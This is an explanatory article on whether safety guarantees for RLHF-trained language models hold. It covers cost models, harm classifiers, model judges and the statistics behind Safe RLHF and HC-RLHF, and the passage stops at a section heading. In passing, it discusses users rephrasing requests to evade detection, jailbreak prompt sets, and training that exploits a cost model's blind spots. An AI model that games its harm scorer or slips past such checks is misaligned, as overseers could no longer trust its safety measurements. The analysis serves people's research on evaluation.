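# Whether safety guarantees for language models hold: cost models, harm classifiers and actual harm

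## What a safety guarantee for a language model refers to

A safety guarantee for a language model is a mathematical statement that some measure of harm in the model's responses stays below a limit, usually with a stated chance of error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method with such a guarantee. Under the settings used in one experiment, the guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, the average cost of the model's responses is at most zero. Each of these terms has a technical meaning, and the guarantee is expressed as a limit on cost rather than directly on harm.

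"90% confidence" describes a procedure in which developers train a model on one set of prompts and test it on another. If they repeated it many times, with a fresh random draw of prompts each time, at most one run in ten would end with a model whose true average cost is above zero. The figure is not a share of responses, so a model that passes at 90% confidence could give a harmful answer to one prompt in five, or to one in a million.

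The "average" is taken over all the prompts that users might send, weighted by how often they send them, and over all the responses that the model might give. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +15 average −0.3, which is within the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which Chittepu and colleagues extend, first applies the limit to every response, then relaxes it to an average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce a limit on every possible response. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) uses the term "safety guarantee" even more loosely, for a limit on average cost without giving a probability that the limit is met. One of the paper's models met a limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but with a spread of 16.70 around that average. If the spread is a standard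 deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of that model's responses had a cost above zero.

"Cost" is the output of a cost model, a second model trained on human judgments of harmfulness. It scores a prompt and response together, and a higher score means more harmful. Dai and colleagues set zero as the border between safe and unsafe responses. Whether zero marks the same border in another cost model depends on how its developers trained it.

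### How human preferences train a language model

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows such a model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the name, followed by executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts, as a web page might. Developers use human preferences to turn such a model into an assistant that answers questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard three-step method.

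1. Labellers write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Labellers rank several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any prompt and response a single number.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model of step 1.

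From the third step on, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model rests on a simple assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

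P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five to every score would not change any prediction.

Labellers who rank responses for overall quality soon find that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. A labeller who can record only one ranking has to weigh the two qualities, and the ranking doesn't show how much weight each received. Ouyang and colleagues, who faced the same conflict, had labellers put helpfulness first while collecting training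 data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. For the first set, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful response. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The two qualities conflicted so strongly that a model trained mainly to recognise one did much worse than chance at recognising the other. Dai and colleagues trained two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They then trained the policy to maximise reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. Scoring harmfulness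 separately lets a developer set a limit on it and try to prove that a policy stays within that limit.

### Why a model does the scoring

People could in principle score every response themselves, but training produces too many. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularized learning a reward from comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which covered video games and simulated robots. They considered direct human scoring impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Language models pose the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning step, with no human labels, because the reward model supplied every score.

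Testing also takes many scores. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts and five responses to each, or 10,000 scores for every model they compared. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at between one dollar and more than ten, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. At those prices, human labels for a test of that size would cost from $10,000 to $100,000 or more, and AI labels less than $100. The gap seems to have widened. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4, for a summarisation task and excluding the cost of training annotators. These are rough comparisons, since comparing two summaries is different work from judging harm.

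People still label the examples beforehand from which the scoring model learns. The second release of *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset for this purpose, contains 333,963 human annotations of 99,734 question-and-answer pairs. A model trained on such data can then score any number of new responses. Developers can also reduce the amount of human labeling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed about ten written principles.

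Cost models are one of several tools used to score responses for harm. A harm classifier is a model trained to label a response harmful or harmless, often by category of harm. A judge is a general language model instructed by a prompt or rubric to assess whether a response is harmful. "Scorer" refers to any of the three where the differences between them do not matter.

### Four links between a guarantee and harm

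A limit on average cost is a limit on harm only if four things hold:

1. The finite sample of responses in the test stands for all the responses that the policy would give to prompts from the same source.
2. The prompts and responses in the test stand for those in deployment.
3. The scorer stands for human judgment.
4. Human judgment stands for harm in the world.

Statistics alone can justify only the step from a sample to all responses. Suppose a scorer flags 17 of 100 responses drawn at random. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share it would flag among all responses is about 10% to 24%. With 10,000 responses and the same share flagged, the interval narrows to between 16.3% and 17.7%. The calculation requires random, independent draws and a sample large enough for the usual approximations, but it doesn't depend on what the scorer flags. A developer who raises the confidence level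 from 90% to 99%, or tests on a million responses instead of a thousand, strengthens this step but not the other three.

Whether a guarantee carries over from testing to deployment depends on what users do. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in deployment. They note that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts or responses on which developers checked a system and those on which it is used. Its effect can be large even when the policy does not change. Suppose a policy answers 20% of dangerous requests harmfully and never does harm otherwise. If dangerous requests make up 1% of test prompts but 5% of real prompts, the share of harmful responses rises from 0.2% in testing to 1% in deployment.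 The form of use can also shift. Dai and colleagues trained and tested on single questions with single answers, whereas people hold long conversations with chatbots.

The scorer can stand in for human judgment only if its verdicts agree with human-judged harm, which is the label that careful human raters would give a response under a stated definition of harm. Raters using different definitions will label the same text differently. Only a comparison with human labels can establish the agreement. The scorer is further removed from human judgment when a language model labelled its training data, as in *Constitutional AI*, because it has learned how that model applied written principles.

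Actual harm is the damage that follows when someone reads a response, uses it or acts on it, but a rater sees only the text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They point out that toxic text does damage in a customer chatbot but can be useful as training data for a toxicity detector. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contains violent content or denigrates a protected group. A response can also look harmful but be useless in practice. *Constitutional AI* includes an example in which a model tells a user to get into a neighbour's wifi with an app called VeryEasyHack. The advice is made up and gets nobody onto the network. Most raters would presumably still label the response harmful, and they would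 be right under a definition that covers willingness to assist.

### Counting a scorer's errors

Four quantities describe how well a scorer agrees with human raters. The true harm rate, θ, is the share of a policy's responses that humans judge harmful. The flagged rate, p, is the share that the scorer calls harmful; for a cost model this can mean the share with a cost above zero. Sensitivity, s, is the share of the responses humans judge harmful that the scorer also flags, and those it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate, f, is the share of the responses humans judge harmless that the scorer flags. Because human judgment is the standard in these definitions, even good values don't establish the fourth link.

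Take 100 responses that both human raters and a scorer have labelled:

| | Flagged by the scorer | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human judgment | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless by human judgment | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Here θ is 10% and p is 17%. The scorer catches 8 of the 10 harmful responses, so s is 80%, and it wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so f is 10%. The scorer classifies 89 of the 100 responses correctly, but more than half of the responses it flags are harmless, because there are nine times as many harmless responses as harmful ones.

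A developer without human labels has only the bottom row of the table, which shows 17 flags. In this example, the flagged rate is higher than the actual rate of harm. But the scorer would also flag 17 responses if 30 of the 100 were harmful and it caught only 10 of those, while flagging 7 of the 70 harmless ones. Then f would still be 10% and p 17%, but θ would be 30%. A tighter confidence interval around p would not distinguish the two cases.

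Both s and f depend on the responses being scored as well as on the scorer, and training changes those responses. In the method of Chittepu and colleagues, the cost model that scores the final test also steers the policy during training. Goodhart's law, which Lambert applies to reward models, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training makes low-cost responses more likely, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost. A sensitivity of 80% measured on the untrained policy's responses may therefore overestimate the sensitivity on the released policy's responses.

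## How cost models and harm classifiers are built, and what their scores mean

Several later methods adopted the cost model that Dai and colleagues built in 2023. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) trains a policy against a reward model and a cost model in the same way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces its answer. The meaning of a cost score depends on the labels and the formula that developers used to train the cost model.

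### What the annotators recorded

In the first of two stages, the annotators hired by Dai and colleagues labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm from *BeaverTails*. The categories include terrorism, self-harm and child abuse, but also lying, adult content and discussion of divisive political topics. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, so the "unsafe" label can cover both a partisan opinion and a plan for an attack.

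The annotators then saw two responses to the same prompt and ranked them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Each prompt had three to six different responses, and any two could be compared, so six responses gave up to 15 pairs. For the cost model, each pair came with a ranking of which response was more harmful and a sign for each response, +1 if it was harmful and −1 if it was harmless. The ranking alone would not show whether both responses were harmful, both were harmless, or only one was harmful.

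A data annotation firm recruited the annotators. Of about 200 candidates, 70 reached the required 90% agreement with the researchers' answer key. The researchers then checked at least 10% of every batch of labels and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of those they checked. They did not aim for full agreement, partly because of the expense and partly because it might have added their own biases to the data.

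The annotators agreed with each other much less often. They agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. These figures presumably refer to the rankings, since the single-preference version had no safety labels. Two people who pick between two responses at random agree half the time, so 66.53% is modest. Many of the disagreements may involve pairs that are about equally harmful, but the cost model learns from those rankings too.

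### The comparison loss and the classification terms

To build the cost model, Dai and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Let C(A) be the cost of response A, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the function in the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators ranked A as more harmful than B, the comparison loss for the pair is

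−log σ(C(A) − C(B)).

Training adjusts the model to make this loss small across all pairs, which pushes the cost of A up relative to the cost of B. Dai and colleagues add two classification terms. If h is the sign of a response (+1 or −1), the full loss is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(h(A) · C(A)) − log σ(h(B) · C(B)).

The added terms are small when harmful responses have costs well above zero and harmless ones have costs well below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The content of this response doesn't need to be known. A harmful label counts as ranking a response above it in cost, and a harmless label counts as ranking a response below it.

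Without the classification terms nothing would fix the border, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. The costs could even shift by a different amount for every prompt and leave the comparison loss unchanged. Suppose one cost model gives A and B the costs 2 and −1, and another gives them 5 and 2:

| Costs of A and B | Comparison loss | Full loss if A is harmful and B harmless | Full loss if both are harmful |
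|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.05 | 2.18 | 0.18 |

Both models fit the ranking equally well and predict that 95% of people would call A the more harmful response. But one model puts B on the safe side of zero and the other puts it on the unsafe side, so the safe/unsafe labels are needed to choose between them.

The classification terms let us read a cost roughly as a probability. If those terms alone shaped the scores, σ(C) would be the model's estimate of the chance that an annotator would label the response harmful. A cost of 0 would mean a 50% chance, −1 about 27%, and −3 about 5%, so a response that scores just below 0 may well be harmful. The comparison loss also shapes the scores, so these percentages are only approximate. Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at −3 instead of 0 in their second and third rounds of training.

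Dai and colleagues tested the cost models from their three rounds on pairs from the annotated data. The models ranked 74% to 76% of the pairs as the annotators had. Annotators often disagree, so much higher figures were unlikely. The models matched the safe/unsafe label for 95.6% of responses in the first round, but for only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts they had written to provoke failures in the latest policy, which may explain the drop. A unified cost model, trained on data from all rounds and used to compare the finished policies, got 85.8% of the labels right and about one in seven wrong. The figure does not show how many of the errors were harmful responses labeled safe.

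### A zero without an anchor

Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model with the comparison loss alone. They object that the classification terms artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. They still use zero as the threshold in their main experiments, and in their plots they count every response with a cost above zero as harmful. By the argument above, the comparison loss does not set the border between safe and unsafe responses at zero.

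A small penalty on the square of each cost could still fix the position of zero. Dai and colleagues include this penalty in their full training formula, with a weight of 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the other two. Chittepu and colleagues describe no normalisation of their own, but they built on the same code and used the published settings except where they state otherwise, so their cost model may also have had this penalty.

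The penalty would remove the ambiguity, but it would put zero in the wrong place. For the pair whose costs differ by 3, the penalty favours 1.5 and −1.5, which have the smallest sum of squares of any two costs with that difference. Zero then falls midway between the two responses, whether they are a harmful response and a refusal, two polite refusals, or two sets of instructions for making a bomb. With more responses to a prompt, zero falls at their average. A cost below zero would mean that a response is less harmful than the average response to that prompt in the training data.

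That describes a model that can set a separate offset for every prompt. In practice one network scores all prompts, and it may learn that refusals usually rank as less harmful and give them low costs everywhere. Costs can then be partly comparable across prompts. Only a comparison with safe/unsafe labels can show how comparable they are and where harmful responses begin on the scale. If the penalty had zero weight, the offset would depend on the new layer's random starting values and on the course of training.

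The guarantee remains valid because it concerns the cost model's average output, whatever that output means. But an average of at most zero does not by itself show that the responses are safe, since subtracting 10 from every cost would lower the average by 10 without changing any response or predicted ranking. The paper's finding that 97% to 99% of its policies' responses were safe depends on the same threshold of zero.

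Chittepu and colleagues also had a GPT model compare responses to 100 new prompts. For one of the three base models, it rated the trained policy more harmless than the version before reinforcement learning in 85 cases and less harmless in 7. This supports the claim that training reduced harmfulness, but a comparison between two policies also cannot show which cost score separates safe responses from unsafe ones. A developer could estimate that score by having people label a few hundred responses as safe or unsafe and checking at what score the labels tend to change.

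### Harmless pairs and alarming words

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise the older cost model, even with its classification terms, partly because a ranking requires one of two harmless responses to be scored as worse. As the number of responses to a prompt increases, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of safety labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels and push a harmless response's cost above zero. In their worked example, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators rank another safe response as slightly more harmful. They calculate that with five responses to the prompt, the best-fitting cost for the second response is about +0.1.

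The calculation counts each response's safety label only once. The formula of Dai and colleagues includes the labels of both responses in every pair, so if a response appears in ten comparisons, the formula counts its label ten times. When the ranking and the label have equal weight, the best-fitting cost in the example is half of −0.9, or −0.45, which is still on the safe side of zero. Ranking harmless responses does pull their costs towards zero, and small errors can then push them above it. But the example does not show that the published formula misclassifies safe responses by design.

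Another example in the paper reverses the two responses in the older formula, which takes the more harmful one first. The example correctly gives the unsafe response a higher cost (2.61) than the safe one (−0.92), but the paper reports a loss of 12.2. With the responses in the correct positions, the loss is about 0.44.

The other objection is that the older cost model scores responses by their alarming words rather than their meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the policy answers that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The older model gives this answer a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gives an unsafe score, 0.70, to a flat refusal to explain how to trick people into revealing government data. Neither answer helps anyone do harm, but both contain words such as "lock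 picking" or "unethical".

These cases show false positives, but a badly placed cutoff would also produce them. Pandit and colleagues print four such examples together. The older model scores the three safe answers 0.68, 0.70 and 0.80, and the unsafe one 0.84. It classifies all four as unsafe, but because the unsafe answer scores highest, a cutoff of 0.82 would separate them correctly. Four selected examples can't show whether the words or the cutoff caused the errors. Trying every possible cutoff on a large set of labelled responses could.

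### A cost model trained on labels alone

The replacement that Pandit and colleagues propose does without rankings. They started from the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, retrained its last six layers and added a layer that outputs a number c between 0 and 1. Each training example is a prompt and a response with a label t, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

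−[t · log c + (1 − t) · log(1 − c)].

The loss falls as c approaches 1 for examples labeled "unsafe" and as c approaches 0 for examples labeled "safe". The threshold is 0.5. Every example has an absolute label, which fixes the scale, so the problem of the drifting zero does not arise.

The team collected about 3,680 examples and used 2,500 for training. A human expert wrote and labelled around 2,280 of the full set, many of them with alarming words in harmless contexts. Language models such as GPT and DeepSeek generated another 650, which people labelled. A further 550 came from the data of Dai and colleagues, and 200 came from prompts in the style of JailbreakBench, a public collection of prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

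The definition of harm is strict and counts any response with information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. In one example, a user who wanted ideas for a dystopian novel asked how citizens might smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggested secret codes, hidden messages in art and private networks. The human label was "unsafe", and the new model's score was 0.994. Other careful raters might well disagree with that label. A high score from this model means that a response resembles what this team calls unsafe.

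The paper's 98% accuracy figure comes from 48 examples, 27 safe and 21 unsafe. The model caught all 21 unsafe examples, but with so few unsafe examples, a perfect result is still consistent with a true sensitivity as low as about 84%, at the 95% confidence level.

A larger comparison used 1,000 prompts from the team's own test data. A policy trained with the older method (Safe RLHF) and one trained with the new method (CS-RLHF) each answered every prompt, and both cost models scored all the answers. The table shows how a human expert judged the answers that each cost model passed as safe. The paper refers to "human experts" at one point and a single expert at others, but names no one. The team did its annotation in-house.

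| Policy that wrote the responses | Cost model | Passed as safe | Safe according to the expert | Unsafe according to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Older | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Older | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | New | 898 | 842 | 56 |

When either model passed a response as safe, the expert agreed in 91% to 94% of cases, slightly more often for the older model. But the older model passed far fewer responses. The expert confirmed at least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe, and the older model passed only 86 safe ones. Its false positive rate was therefore at least 88% on these responses, and it was at least 74% on the other policy's.

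The table also implies an upper limit on the new model's sensitivity, which the paper does not mention. At least 714 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses were safe, so at most 286 were harmful. The new model passed 72 harmful responses as safe, so it caught at most 214 of 286, or 75%. On the CS-RLHF responses it caught at most 102 of 158, or 65%. The older model passed 8 and 13 harmful responses from the same two sets, so its sensitivity was higher on both. Pandit and colleagues call their method about eight times more efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but the table supports that figure only for the number of responses passed as safe (786 for the new model and 94 for the older one). The new model is much better at recognising safe answers, which matters for a useful assistant, but missed harmful responses are the more serious error for a safety guarantee.

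The new model did better on the Safe RLHF test data. The team retrained it on the corresponding training data and tested both models on 1,000 labelled examples. The older model flagged all 534 unsafe examples, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model flagged 526 of the unsafe examples and 22 of the safe ones. The new model was therefore correct on 97.0% of the examples and the older one on 57.8%. The older model's score is far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured for their own cost models. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different version of the model, cutoff or text format. Until someone explains the gap, their results are weak evidence about how the older model performs when set up as its developers intended.

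XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, tests the effect of alarming words more directly. It contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues averaged the shares of correct outcomes on the two groups, with a weight of 0.7 for the harmless prompts and 0.3 for the harmful ones. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the new cost model scored 0.91, the older one 0.07 and human raters 0.89. On the CS-RLHF policy's responses, the scores were 0.96, 0.32 and 0.92.

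The new model's scores are higher than the human raters' scores of 0.89 and 0.92. Human verdicts are the standard here, so a perfect scorer would match those numbers exactly, and the difference is error. On the CS-RLHF responses to harmless prompts, the new model counted 241 outcomes as correct, compared with the raters' 225, so it counted at least 16 incorrect outcomes as correct. The paper reports only totals, which can be similar even when the model and the raters disagree about individual responses.

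Whether rankings help or hurt a cost model remains open. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost during training improved harmlessness much less than their combined formula did, as judged by GPT-4. They argue that rankings give the policy a direction for improvement, while labels only show where the border is. Pandit and colleagues found the reverse when they replaced the older cost model with theirs and kept the rest of the training method. On JailbreakBench, the share of responses that human evaluators called safe rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. Their cost model also used a newer base model, and the two experiments used different classifiers, so neither result isolates the effect of the formula.

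### Harm classifiers and judges

Pandit and colleagues use a harm classifier as their cost model. Developers also use harm classifiers to test a finished policy. Whoever builds a classifier must decide whether it takes the prompt, the response or both as input, which kinds of content count as harmful, and at what score a response is flagged. Each decision changes the share of responses flagged, even if the policy stays the same.

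Accuracy also depends on the mix of examples in the test. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, the older cost model flagged all of the unsafe examples (100% sensitivity) and 91% of the safe ones (the false positive rate). Its accuracy was 57.8% because nearly half of the examples were safe. If 95% of the examples were unsafe, a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have an accuracy above 95%. Changing only the share of unsafe examples does not change sensitivity or the false positive rate.

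WildGuard, a public classifier from 2024, labels a model's response as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues used both WildGuard and human evaluators to judge the responses of four policies to the 200 JailbreakBench prompts.

| Cost model | Training method | Unsafe according to humans | Unsafe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Older | New | 32.5% | 36.5% |
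| New | Older | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| New | New | 8.5% | 6.5% |

WildGuard and the humans ranked the policies in the same order, and their rates differ by at most four percentage points. WildGuard flagged more responses than the humans did for the three less safe policies. For the safest policy it flagged fewer, 13 against 17, so it missed at least 4 of the 17 responses that the humans called unsafe, a sensitivity of at most 76%. These numbers are small, but a scorer can overestimate harm for one policy and underestimate it for another on the same prompts.

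A judge is a language model that scores answers using a written rubric, without being trained for the task. Chittepu and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with a rubric that lists the same 14 categories of harm as the annotation guidelines of Dai and colleagues. The judge reads a question and two answers and gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. Under the rubric, safe answers should score above 5 and harmful ones below 5. The researchers randomised the order of the answers because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

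The wording of such a rubric in effect defines harm, and this one mixes in other qualities. Under its instructions, answers that follow the user's instructions should score higher, and an answer that is already harmless should aim to be more helpful. An answer can therefore win on "harmlessness" by being more useful. The researchers report only which policy won, lost or tied, so their results don't use the border at 5. Another of their rubrics, taken from the Safe RLHF code, uses one score for harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, with priority for harmlessness. Scores from the two rubrics measure different things, even with the same model as the judge.

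Dai and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons between a model judge and people in this line of work. GPT-4 and human evaluators each compared the policies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. From the starting model to the final policy, the harmlessness rating rose by 268 points according to GPT-4 and 238 according to the humans. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would beat the starting model in 82% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 80% of those judged by humans. GPT-4 and the humans differed more on helpfulness, with gains of 245 and 364 points, or win rates of 80% and 89%. GPT-4 came close to the human result when comparing the harmlessness of two policies, but estimating a harm rate requires verdicts on single responses, and those could still be wrong more often than the ratings suggest.

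## What the published guarantees prove

Some published guarantees limit the average cost over all responses, while others limit the total cost of each response. Several also assume that training has found the best possible policy, which nobody can check for a language model.

### Safe RLHF and the limit on average cost

Most of this work starts from Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues. For a prompt x and a response y, with r for the reward model and C for the cost model, training tries to

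maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0.

E stands for the average over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them.

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number, so Dai and colleagues turned the limit into a penalty. The policy maximises E[r] − λ · E[C], called the Lagrangian, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. At λ = 0.5, the full answer scores 4 and the refusal 3, so training favours the full answer. At λ = 1, they score 2 and 5, so training favours the refusal. During training, λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

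This procedure pushes the average cost towards the limit, but as Chittepu and colleagues point out, it gives no probability that the finished policy meets the limit. Training can stop while the average is still too high, and the average is itself an estimate from a sample of responses. The theory of such methods, Pandit and colleagues add, covers the average over all the policies that training passes through, but developers release only one, usually the last.

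If such a limit affects which policy is best, the most helpful policy that respects it has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives this for LARA, a method that applies the same limit without retraining the language model. A policy that meets the limit only on estimated costs can therefore easily have a true expected cost slightly above it.

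LARA estimates λ from a small set of calibration prompts, with several responses to each from the unchanged model. The average cost of the ideal policy never rises as λ grows, so a search that repeatedly halves an interval finds the right value. The theorem bounds the error in the estimate of λ, assuming a fixed cost model with bounded scores. It does not give a probability that the deployed system's average cost is within the limit. The link between λ and average cost is exact only for an ideal sampler of complete responses. When the system applies the score to one word fragment at a time, the paper calls the result a heuristic. It also warns that λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in deployment.

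### HC-RLHF and the held-out test

Chittepu and colleagues add the missing probability in High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). They use the Seldonian framework, a general design for learning algorithms in which the user sets a limit on bad behaviour and a tolerated chance δ of breaking it. With τ as the limit on cost, the excess cost of a policy is

g = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

and the aim is that the algorithm ends with g ≤ 0 with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In their main experiments τ is 0 and δ is 0.1.

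The algorithm splits the prompts into two sets, trains a candidate policy on one and keeps the other for a safety test. In some experiments the test set contained 4,000 prompts.

Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit. Instead of requiring the average cost to be at most τ, it requires

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

The factor K depends on δ, the number of responses in each training step and the size of the test set. The safety margin must be large because training compares many candidate policies on the same data, and the selected policy will look better on that data than it is. If the batch size in the formula is the 32 responses that each processor handled at once, K is about 0.97, so the average must be almost one standard deviation below the limit. The algorithm enforces this stricter limit with a multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, so training may still fail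 to meet it.

The candidate then answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. From m scores, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

U = average score + t · (standard deviation) / √m.

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. With 4,000 scores and a standard deviation of 10, the second term is 0.20. A candidate with an average score of −0.5 has an upper bound of −0.30 and passes. One with an average of −0.1 has an upper bound of +0.10 and fails, although its measured average is below zero.

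If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. In the theory, this outcome has an excess cost of zero, so it counts as safe. The developer then decides what to use. Chittepu and colleagues mention going back to the base model, but the test has established nothing about that model.

The proof, for τ = 0, has four steps:

1. A failure means that the algorithm returned a policy whose true average cost is above zero. "No Solution Found" can't be a failure, so the candidate must have passed the test, which means U ≤ 0.
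2. If the true average is above zero and U is at most zero, the true average is above U.
3. The test prompts played no part in training, so the scores on them are independent draws whose expected value is the candidate's true average cost. The t-distribution then makes the probability that the true average exceeds U at most δ.
4. A failure requires that event, so the probability of a failure is also at most δ.

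The third step assumes that the average of the scores follows a bell curve. This is usually a good approximation for thousands of scores, but it can fail if a few very rare responses have enormous costs. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It needs only a known range for the scores, but it gives a wider margin. With 4,000 scores between −20 and 20, the margin would be 0.68 instead of 0.20 as in the example above.

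For other limits, the algorithm as printed has a gap because it compares the bound on the average cost with zero instead of with the limit τ. At τ = −4, a policy with an average cost of −1 could therefore pass. The omission is probably a slip in the write-up, and subtracting τ from each score repairs the proof.

The theorem limits the share of runs that end with a bad policy, which is different from the share of released policies that are bad. Suppose a training method always produced policies with a true average just above the limit of zero. About one in ten would pass the test by luck, so the theorem would hold, but every released policy would be over the limit. A developer who tested ten such policies, each on fresh prompts, would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass.

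None of the four steps depends on how the candidate was trained. The pessimistic limit makes a pass more likely, but the guarantee comes entirely from the held-out test. A developer could apply the same test to a policy from Safe RLHF and get the same guarantee.

The guarantee concerns the cost model's scores, and the proof doesn't depend on how good that model is. The proof requires only that the scoring function stay fixed and, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test.

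### How HC-RLHF performed

To check the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on their smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 prompts resampled from the same pool each time. The same cost model then scored each policy on a large held-out dataset. No policy had an average cost above zero, so none counted as a failure. If the runs were independent, 0 failures in 30 would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Because the runs shared a pool of prompts, they are not fully independent, and the true limit may be somewhat higher.

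All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the same procedure without the test would have had the same record. The pessimistic limit may explain why they all passed, since with the value of K estimated above, it requires a margin nearly 50 times as large as a test on 4,000 responses does. Showing whether the test works would require candidates close to the limit, including some above it.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. They did only one run per limit and acknowledge that this can't establish a failure rate. Both methods met the usual limit of zero, so the difference there is that HC-RLHF includes a safety test.

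Both experiments measured success with the cost model. The only evidence in the paper from a different scorer is a comparison by gpt-4o-mini. For Llama3.2-3B, on 100 new prompts, gpt-4o-mini rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF answer in 29, with 25 ties. If the two policies were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, HC-RLHF had 49 wins, 33 losses and 18 ties. If the comparisons are independent, chance alone would produce a combined split at least this uneven about 1% of the time, so HC-RLHF probably does produce somewhat less harmful answers by gpt-4o-mini's standard. On a separate set of prompts about crime, insults, privacy and similar topics, more than half of the comparisons for Llama3.2-3B were ties.

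### InferenceGuard and a budget for each response

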